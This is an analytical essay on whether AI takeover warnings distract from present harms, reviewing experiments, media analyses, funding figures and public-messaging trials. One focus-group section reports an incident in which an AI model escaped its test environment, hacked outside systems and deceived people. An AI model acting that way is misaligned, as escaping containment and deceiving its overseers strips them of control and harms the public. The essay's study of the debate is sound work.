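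Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender set out the case more fully that year in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. Companies, they argue, publish weak research about imaginary dangers, and regulators who take it seriously look in the wrong place. Their argument needs four claims:

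1. AI already does serious harm.
2. Takeover warnings win attention from the public and from lawmakers.
3. Much of that attention would otherwise have gone to present harms.
4. Present harms deserve it more, because a takeover is unlikely or imaginary.

Few people on either side dispute that AI already does harm, or that takeover warnings get noticed. Critics who call the warnings a distraction also assume that the attention would otherwise have gone to present harms. That could be false even if takeover is a fantasy, because people who read about extinction might otherwise have read about something unrelated, such as sports. Even where the two topics do compete for attention, the warnings are a distraction only if present harms deserve that attention more. If a takeover were likely, some loss of attention to other problems might be worth it, and "distraction" would be the wrong word.

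*Nature*'s editors also wrote that talk of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". This claim is separate from the distraction hypothesis, because companies might profit from frightening talk even if nobody became less worried about bias or lost jobs.

### Price's reply, and the mugger

Price thinks the editors overlooked a basic rule of risk management. The worse a possible disaster, the less likely it needs to be before people should pay attention to it. One way to write the rule is that a risk deserves attention when

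probability × loss > cost of paying attention

If the loss is a thousand times larger, the probability can be a thousand times smaller and the risk still qualifies.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied its booster seals, warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers, and the shuttle exploded with seven people aboard. NASA's managers had been aiming for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price argues that *Nature*'s editors, who lacked the expertise of leading AI scientists, made a similar mistake when they dismissed those scientists' concerns. He places the heavier burden of proof on people who want to set the danger aside, because wrongly ignoring a possible catastrophe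 does far more harm than investigating one needlessly.

Philosophers call the standard objection "Pascal's mugging". A stranger threatens to kill a billion people by magic unless you hand over your wallet. You doubt he can, but he can always raise the number of victims until paying looks worthwhile. A rule that required you to pay him would also forbid almost anything, since someone can imagine a catastrophe following from almost any action.

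Price accepts that this is reasonable in general but denies that it applies to AI, where the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". In an often-cited survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. Price suggests using the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. The survey figure is 500,000 times higher, and would still be 500 times higher if the researchers had overestimated the danger a thousandfold.

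This answers the mugger, who has nobody independent to vouch for him, but it doesn't justify every use of the rule. NASA's target of 1 in 100,000, with seven people aboard, means 0.00007 expected deaths per launch. Holding eight billion people to the same number of expected deaths would require a risk of about 1 in 114 trillion. Nobody could show that any technology is that safe, or that giving it up is. Nobody could show that a technology meets even the airline standard, because nobody can measure the chance of a takeover to within one part in 10 million. The rule therefore works well for deciding what to investigate, since a false alarm wastes only some researchers' time, but badly for deciding what to ban, since a mistaken ban could prevent all the medical progress the technology would have brought. Price mostly uses it for the first purpose, but in his airline comparison he uses it for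 the second.

His answer also relies on expert opinion, which is more divided than the 5% figure suggests. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of AI scientists named existential risk when asked what worried them most, and that it did not make the top ten. This doesn't make the danger tiny, because a scientist who gives extinction a 5% chance can still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one respondent called ruling out catastrophe the biggest risk, while another was more worried about "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put both dangerous capabilities and false information among the five most likely sources of severe harm over the next five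 years.

However, many risks clear a low bar, and the rule doesn't rank them. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that priorities should be urgent as well as important, and names a pandemic, the threat of nuclear war and climate change as competitors. Price himself wants people to work on present and future AI risks together, partly because decisions made now may limit the choices available later. He has a good argument against ignoring takeover, but we would need measurements to know whether the attention it gets comes at the expense of present harms.

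### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which stops researchers from choosing a prediction after seeing the results. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

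Participants in the main groups read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not explain the results.

Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" meant the chance of its happening within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it happened. The February experiment asked only about capability. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those two separately in May and about all three in June.

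The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed average ratings. The adjusted P-value accounts for the large number of tests, and researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Rating | Scale | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1–5 | February | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 1–5 | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
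| Capability, existential risks | 1–10 | June | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1–5 | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1–5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1–10 | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 1–10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 1–10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 1–10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
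| Impact, immediate risks | 1–10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they had distracted people from immediate risks, the ratings for those risks should have fallen. Six of the seven estimates rose instead, though only the February one was significant after adjustment. If anything, alarm about catastrophe may have slightly increased concern about immediate risks.

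The exception is May's fall of 0.42 points in the rated impact of immediate risks. It only just missed significance, and it is what we would expect if the warnings distract people, because job losses may look less serious to someone who has just read about extinction. The fall did not recur in the June experiment. Judging from its P-value, the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as May's.

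The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce, although some pairs of results will differ that much if enough are compared. The experiments also differed. Half of the May participants were British, and each May participant rated one statement per category, while everyone in June rated all of them. A real effect among British readers therefore remains possible, and only another British sample could settle whether it exists.

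At the start, in June, participants rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones and AI as more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential risks include human extinction. Either participants did not picture extinction when they answered, or a ten-point scale is too narrow to show the difference. Price's rule depends entirely on the difference in impact, and these participants do not seem to have applied it.

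Hopeful headlines might also distract people from present harms, perhaps more effectively than warnings do, since they give readers a reason to relax about AI altogether. Hoes and Gilardi's main article gives coefficients only for the existential-risk headlines, so its conclusion doesn't cover hopeful ones. The data are public, and comparing the benefits group with the control group would test whether hopeful headlines distract people.

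### Ratings and priorities

The article's title states without qualification that the warnings "do not distract". The text makes the more cautious claim that there is no "consistent evidence" that they do. Hoes was more cautious still in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The experiments support the two more cautious claims.

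Participants in the experiments saw five headlines once. Months of coverage could have a different effect, and so could a warning from someone they trust. The experiments also date from the first half of 2024, when AI systems could do much less and a takeover may have seemed more remote.

Ratings also don't require people to choose between issues. In the attitude formula, ratings of likelihood and impact mostly measure beliefs, whereas distraction is a drop in the weight given to an issue. Someone can rate both extinction and job losses at eight out of ten and still write their only letter to a representative about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in the first two experiments, but they base their conclusion on the ratings. A stricter test would ask people to divide a fixed sum between causes, with or without seeing a warning first.

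Even so, the experiments provide evidence on a question that people on both sides mostly answered by assertion before 2025. Anyone who says that takeover warnings make the public care less about bias or unemployment now has to explain why the 10,800 people in the experiments showed so little sign of it. The warnings may also displace less concern than critics assume, because extinction was the least effective theme in the message tests in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025).

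### Newspapers, budgets and parliaments

A person can become more worried about both AI takeover and present harms, but the two may still compete for limited news coverage, research funding and parliamentary time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this competition as the part of the dispute that Hoes and Gilardi leave open, and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

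The best figures are for news coverage. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries about AI's negative effects, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used an AI model to sort the effects into categories.

| Category | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal risks, such as lost jobs and political manipulation | 50.6% |
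| Legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety risks, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, so some articles covered several kinds of harm, and a mention of extinction did not always displace another topic. If every article that raised existential risk had replaced one about a present harm, the loss would have been about one article in 14. The model sorted articles only moderately accurately, and the sample leaves out most articles behind paywalls. In a simple count, a front-page story also has the same weight as a paragraph on page 20. Above all, shares can't show crowding out. To test for that, researchers would have to check whether coverage of present harms fell in the weeks when coverage of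 extinction rose.

Readers may also get different warnings depending on the politics of the outlets they read. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, found that when American outlets covered failures of AI safety, right-leaning ones concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote more about weak guardrails on existing chatbots. Where coverage splits this way, the two subjects compete less for space within an outlet, but some readers may hear about only one of them.

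*From Paperclips to Bombs* reports that discussion on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in existential risk, moved towards tangible risks after ChatGPT came out, and that most authors there wrote about both existential and tangible risks. If talk of takeover crowds out other subjects anywhere, it should do so there. The findings are the opposite of what that hypothesis predicts, though they come from one unusual community.

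*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reviews the available evidence on money and politics and finds the distraction hypothesis largely unsupported. Google searches for AI ethics held steady or grew as warnings about extinction spread, and funders kept supporting groups that work on present harms. In 2021, for example, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. These figures are reassuring, but they are weak evidence because ChatGPT raised interest in everything to do with AI, and nobody knows how much the ethics groups would have received without the extinction warnings.

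Governments also considered both present harms and catastrophic risk. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement, and in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. The critics' best example is the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, which emphasised existential risk. A summit has a fixed agenda, so time spent on one subject is not available for another. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally favour global dangers, as climate summits favour warming over local air pollution. That explains the summit's focus, but it does not show that present harms lost no attention as a result.

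Arvind Narayanan, who helped to develop the normal-technology view, once accepted the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong. He considers the warnings' effect on individual opinion separately from their effect on the coalitions that lobby governments, and he thinks events have not borne out the fears about either. In his view, AI ethics and AI safety campaigners have often benefited from each other's work since the 2023 order, despite their reluctance to cooperate.

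How much work on takeover risk competes with work on present harms depends partly on the remedy. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on today's problems could also help prevent extinction. According to an essay in Noema, a flawed and not very intelligent system in charge of nuclear missiles is more likely to cause mass death than a superintelligent one. Fixing such a system would satisfy people worried about either problem. But removing biased material from training data, an example from Swoboda and colleagues, may do little about a system that resists control. A regulator with one team of engineers would have to decide which problem to work on first.

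### Warnings from people who profit

Critics accuse AI companies of using takeover warnings to distract from present harms. A writer in Undark observes that executives give up far less by pointing to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with bias, surveillance and energy use. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever Receding Horizon of the Future* gives the example of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who signed the extinction statement at about the time he suggested that European rules on privacy, copyright and policing might drive his company out of Europe. Bender renewed the accusation in 2026, telling the BBC that the warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

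Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the strategy would make sense. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than talk of extinction does. They add that tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening people about AI invites more regulation. Hoes and Gilardi's results support their doubt, since they suggest that such warnings would do little to make the public forget about bias.

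The tobacco comparison is less convincing. A deadlier cigarette is no more useful to a smoker, but an AI system powerful enough to be dangerous may also be very valuable. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained that the company's agreements stopped staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. Swoboda and colleagues also cite this as a sign that OpenAI wanted less talk of danger. But a company could welcome general talk of distant dangers and still want to silence employees about specific ones.

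Whether or not executives are sincere, their interest affects how much a listener can learn from their warnings. If a chief executive would be just as likely to issue a warning if the danger weren't real, hearing it should neither raise nor lower a listener's estimate of the danger. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee would have a 20% chance of giving up a job to speak out if the danger was real and a 5% chance if it wasn't. A listener who began with a 10% estimate should raise it to about 31% after hearing that employee speak out.

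By this standard, Geoffrey Hinton's warning counts for more than Altman's signature. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* proposed a much tougher test for executives: if they thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. None of the big companies did. An executive who expects rivals to carry on regardless could keep building without lying about the danger, but the public then has little reason to treat the warning as evidence.

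When someone makes a personal sacrifice to give a warning, the sacrifice is good evidence that they believe it but weaker evidence that it is true. Among thousands of employees at AI companies, a few will be sincerely but mistakenly alarmed. The colleagues who stay know much the same facts, and their decision to stay is evidence against the warning.

The test also applies to people who call the warnings a distraction. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems with AI deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on doomsday at the 2023 summit. Both had a commercial reason to want less fear of powerful AI. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development. Nearly everyone in this debate has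 an interest in it, so an interest alone is not enough to discredit an argument.

The Thiokol engineers spoke against the wishes of their managers and their biggest customer, which made them credible. They also brought data on what might happen to the seals. An AI company that publishes a test outsiders can repeat also provides data, so its motives for publishing matter much less.

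## Which messages change opinions or move people to act?

Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rate AI's dangers after reading headlines. Campaigners and companies usually want people to go further and back a law, sign a petition or drop their opposition to a product. Several teams have tested which messages about AI achieve this, and their results seem to conflict largely because the teams measured different outcomes.

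### Preference, concern, support and action

Researchers and campaigners may call a message effective if it does well on any of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| Preference | People pick the message as more compelling than others |
| Concern | People rate a danger as likelier or more serious than they would have without the message |
| Policy support | More people favour a law or other government action |
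| Action | More people sign a petition, give money or write to a representative |

People's opinions, stated intentions and actions can differ widely. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Among those who read no message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45% said they would sign a petition. At the end of the survey, participants received a link to the petition they had chosen on Change.org. Only about 3% of the whole sample, roughly 340 people, signed.

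Some measures of concern are also much weaker than others. In a small pilot that Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, people read about AI's catastrophic risks for an average of three minutes, and 79% then said they had become more concerned. But people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for, so a comparison with people who read something else would be more convincing.

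Researchers collected most of the data discussed here before autumn 2026, some of it as early as October 2024. People may respond differently to the same messages now.

### Eighteen messages on six themes

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to see which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

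Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and the participant picked the most compelling and the least compelling. A simple version of the resulting score is

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

For example, a hypothetical message that participants saw 3,500 times, and picked as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 500 times, would score 0.2. This method forces people to choose between messages, which Hoes and Gilardi's rating scales did not.

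Messages about jobs had the highest average score. The three messages about children also scored well, and their scores varied least. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest score, while participants tended to pick those about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling. Existential risk came last overall. According to the paper's abstract, it was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

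Each theme was tested with only three messages, so a single message could change its average considerably. The mental health average was low mainly because of one message about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. The other two mental health messages averaged about zero, meaning that people picked them as best and worst almost equally often. A different set of extinction messages might also have scored better. Messages about weapons of mass destruction outscored those about extinction, so people do not seem to reject every message about mass death.

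A larger problem is that these choices don't measure persuasion. Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores always balance out around zero. They would look the same whether every message led thousands of people to write to Congress or none did. The choices may also reflect worries that people already had, so a message that nearly everyone agrees with could top the ranking without changing anyone's mind. In the attitude formula, a participant may pick the jobs message because jobs already carry a large weight, whereas a persuasive message changes the weights.

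A message that is less popular on average may still move more people to act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 700 of 1,000 people prefer a message about jobs and none of them writes a letter, while 300 prefer a message about extinction and 20 of them write one. A campaigner who needs letters would do better with the extinction message. This possibility is worth taking seriously when only about 3% of people sign a petition.

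Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI. They accept that AI could cause human extinction, so the subject's low score is not due to hostility on their part.

### A petition in Britain

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a trial in March 2026 that came closer to measuring action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology founder's post on the forum LessWrong, describes the trial. The lab registered its plan in advance, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, and scored each harm on an index of willingness to act.

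| Harm | Index |
|---|---|
| Environmental harms | 100 |
| Lost jobs | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

By the end of the study, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

Random assignment makes the trial better evidence of persuasion than a choice between messages, because it gives a reason to attribute differences between the groups to what they read. But the founder's post gives no signing rates for individual harms and does not explain how the lab calculated the index. Extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people acted, or that the extinction message produced a seventh as many signatures as the environment message. Suppose, for illustration, that 25% of people would sign after reading nothing, 28% after reading about the environment and 25.4% after reading about extinction. An index based on the gains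 would give the environment 100 and extinction about 13, although the two signing rates differ by less than three percentage points.

A small gap between two groups' signing rates would not show which harm moved more people to sign. The lab planned eight groups per country in the proposal it posted on the funding site Manifund. If it kept to that plan, each British group had about 430 people, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of five percentage points.

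The post is also a second-hand account by someone who wants campaigners to lead with nearer harms. It misreports at least one other study, crediting Trippenbach and colleagues with an argument they do not make, that extinction fails as a story because it lacks a hero or a victim.

It isn't clear who paid for the trial. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Nadel sought $52,747 for the research on behalf of the lab he directs, and had raised nothing with 15 days left in December 2025. The lab's general funders over the previous year included the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund. The climate funder's support is relevant because environmental harms ranked first. Random assignment limits how much a preference could affect the result, but a preference could still affect how the lab wrote the passages.

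According to the post, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more likely to act when they saw the harm as happening now and when they felt concern for others. The lab did not randomly assign people to be made angry, so those who were already politically active may have been angrier to begin with. PsyPost's *moral outrage spreads petitions online* describes research on 24,785 Change.org petitions, which found that outrage helped petitions spread on social media but did not always bring signatures. Similarly, in the climate trial, a gloomy message did more to encourage sharing than effort.

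The founder sees the same pattern outside the survey. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. A petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Signing a petition is easier than attending a march, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The town's residents also had a specific project to oppose and local officials who could refuse it, which may explain their success as much as the environmental theme does.

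### Why jobs did better in the American study

Messages about jobs came first in the American test but scored only 58 in the British trial. This is partly because Trippenbach and colleagues, who ran the American test, did not include messages about environmental harms, which might have pushed jobs into second place. Messages about jobs did better than messages about extinction in both studies.

The studies also measured different responses. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk of losing them to politics. Many thought it was their own responsibility to retrain or protect their position. Someone who thinks this way could always pick the jobs message as the most compelling and still see no reason to sign a petition. A nearby data centre that uses scarce water is harder to deal with alone, so political action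 makes more sense.

National circumstances may account for some of the difference. Trippenbach and colleagues think inflation and living costs made American participants more anxious about work. The two studies were also five months apart, and news can quickly change what people notice. The founder reports that anger about child safety surged in the British participants' written answers in the peak week of a scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok.

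Researchers could separate these explanations by testing the same messages in both countries and recording which ones people prefer and whether they sign. Until then, the high American score for jobs is better evidence of what people worry about than of what will make them act.

### Why do extinction messages do badly?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for extinction's low score. The first draws on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and existing worldview. A message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may therefore get people's attention and then provoke them to dismiss it. But a warning about weapons of mass destruction also reminds people of death, and it scored higher. The theory might still explain part of extinction's low score, but something else would have to explain why people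 find one deadly threat easier to face than another.

Another explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year, which few people would guess. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this makes scenarios such as *AI 2027* feel unrealistic to most readers. Underestimating growth could explain why a rapid takeover seems far-fetched, but it should also weaken warnings about jobs, because those warnings often depend on AI improving quickly. A message can also warn of extinction without mentioning growth.

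Trippenbach and colleagues' remaining explanation is that nobody has personal experience of an AI takeover. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nearly everyone can imagine losing a job or worrying about a child. This explanation fits the ranking best. As evidence, they note that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed low through years of warnings, while searches about AI and suicide jumped in August 2025 after news coverage of a 16-year-old's death, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. But the amount of news coverage could explain those jumps as well as personal relevance.

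Making a risk feel personal may not be enough, however. In the experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues, personal stories made risks feel closer even to participants who disliked AI, but did not always change policy attitudes much. The British trial also linked action to concern for others, which suggests people don't need to be personally at risk to act.

Trippenbach and colleagues say that they inferred these explanations from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. They also treat *The Day After* as having changed opinion on nuclear weapons because viewers knew about Hiroshima and the Second World War. But surveys taken around the broadcast found little change in policy views, so the film does not show that familiar history makes a message about extinction effective.

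A simpler explanation is that many people don't believe a takeover will happen. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite polls in which both experts and the public consider catastrophe unlikely. People who think a danger is far-fetched don't need a psychological defence against it. Others may believe the warning but see nothing they can do about it. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from narratives of inevitable harm and explain how people could design AI differently.

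The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If fear of death is the obstacle, campaigners should soften the message. If people find the danger remote, stories about families may help. If they don't believe in the danger, campaigners need evidence that AI systems can cause it.

### A real incident

Focus groups from summer 2026 provide some support for disbelief as an explanation. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part.

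In the July round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August round, details emerged of an incident in which an AI model had escaped its test environment, hacked outside systems and engaged in deception. Engagious then replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident.

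Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that people in July had dismissed as speculation now seemed plausible. The account gave participants an example of an AI system getting out of control. It did not make death less frightening or exponential growth easier to understand, and the incident had not happened to them or their families. The change fits the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

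Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, so the comparison is not an experiment. The August script also differed in other ways, acknowledging that the dangers sounded like science fiction and replacing the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanising. Engagious does not report the number of participants or name a funder. A randomised trial could easily test the incident's effect by adding it to one of two otherwise identical scripts.

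Participants in the July round supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The measures requested in the August script included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a way to shut systems down in a crisis. Campaigners may therefore be able to win support for some safeguards against a takeover without convincing people that one is likely. Conservatives responded better to specific measures than to "more regulation", and some liberals doubted that governments would enforce the rules competently.

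Trippenbach and colleagues argue that anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety testing, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help with larger dangers. But they warn that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about an AI system that resists human control.

### Promises that sound too large

Engagious also tested a techno-optimist script. Participants did not believe many of its claims about rapid improvements in health, longevity, food production and the economy. They also doubted that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use or serve as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. However, Engagious presented this as the opposition's script and called many of its arguments weak, so a company defending its own product might have written a better one.

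The consultancy Teneo commissioned a randomised survey of 2,004 British adults for *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a study designed to help the optimists' side, with the stated aim of "winning the AI argument" in Britain. In the survey, the most effective message promised shorter waiting times, greater efficiency and better frontline care in the National Health Service. It did better than dramatic visions of how AI might transform society, across age groups and political divides.

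Hopeful and fearful messages may therefore both fail when they ask people to accept a chain of unfamiliar events. A person who has waited months for a hospital appointment can judge whether a shorter wait would help, but has little basis for judging a claim that AI will cure nearly all diseases within a decade, or a warning that it will take over. Such claims may still be true, since people judge plausibility by what they have already seen. The forecasters who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics had the same difficulty.

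### Three speeches about jobs

Battiston and colleagues offer the best evidence on how hopeful and fearful messages compare, though only for messages about AI's economic effects. In October and November 2024, they randomly assigned participants to read one of three speeches by a fictitious politician, or no speech. The optimistic speech promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. The pessimistic speech predicted worse conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech combined the two and called the future uncertain.

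The table gives the change in percentage points compared with people who read no speech.

| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions lost jobs as a concern | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Says they would sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

The warning increased support for government action more than the promise reduced it, but it did not make people more willing to sign a petition. The balanced speech also increased support for government action, but it made people less willing to sign. Whether the balanced speech appears to help campaigners therefore depends on whether a study measures policy support or willingness to sign.

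The paper's subtitle, "politicizing AI reduces mobilization potential", fits the optimistic and balanced speeches better than the pessimistic one. The optimistic speech lowered support for the pessimistic petition by 2.3 points, perhaps because it reassured people who would otherwise have signed. The balanced speech mainly reduced support for the optimistic petition. On this evidence, a warning about jobs neither mobilises nor discourages people.

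The experiment can't show which speech produced the most signatures, because the team could not link signatures on Change.org to what each person had read. The petition results in the table therefore measure only intentions. The survey company also required the petition link to come at the end instead of next to the question about signing. This may be one reason only about one in 14 of those who intended to sign did so, while more than a quarter of Social Change Lab's participants signed. The comparison is rough because the petitions and countries also differed.

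The speeches mostly moved people who had started with the opposite view. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention among pessimists, and the pessimistic one raised concern about jobs mainly among optimists. In the nanotechnology research, by contrast, the same information left people with different values further apart. One possible reason for the difference is that participants in the speech study had to answer questions about the speech correctly before they could continue, whereas outside a survey an optimist can stop reading a gloomy article.

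A single speech appears to have little lasting effect. When the team surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, it no longer found a difference in policy views between those who had read different speeches. Donald Trump's election victory and the collapse of the German government in the meantime may have masked any remaining effect. An Italian provincial government funded the research, and the ROCKWOOL Foundation Berlin paid one author's salary.

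### An evening lecture and a packet of articles

Longer arguments about catastrophe can raise concern, at least among people willing to hear them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, the book's co-author, gave a 13-minute talk. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, followed by audience questions.

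About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. Participants chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by only one range. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

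People who knew a little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Ten people are too few to show that experts found the argument weak, but the pattern fits the earlier finding that messages have more effect on people who know less.

The attendees were unusual in that they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "everyone dies" in its title. Beforehand, 93% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters who were asked about the same statement in a 2023 poll. There was no comparison group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the study. The study suggests that discussion can persuade interested newcomers, but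 it offers little evidence about people who would never attend, and it did not measure whether anyone acted.

Critics have long argued that describing AI in human terms makes people overestimate it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such language in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave American participants seven or eight pages of articles about either chatbots or recommendation systems. One version of the articles described how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The final sample was the 815 participants who passed a reading test.

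The human-like wording made little or no difference to views on job replacement, safety testing or AI's effect on society. But a separate group of 97 people, who read a "Doomsday" packet of unedited articles about catastrophic risks, came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence in safety testing. The clear effect of changing the content rather than the wording supports treating most argument over AI as emphasis framing.

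The "Doomsday" researchers asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, so some of the change could be due to the questions. The evidence was also inconclusive on whether people became more worried about losing control of AI, even though the packet was about catastrophe. It may have worsened readers' opinion of AI in general without convincing them that it would take over. Public science funders in the United States and South Korea supported the work, with no support from companies or campaign groups.

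### Changing the alternative

Support for a policy can also change without persuasion, because people's answers depend on the alternatives they are given. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports the institute's own June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely American voters, which asked about the same kinds of policy alongside different alternatives.

| Choice | Ban | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
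| Ban more powerful AI, or have no regulation | 63% | 17% |
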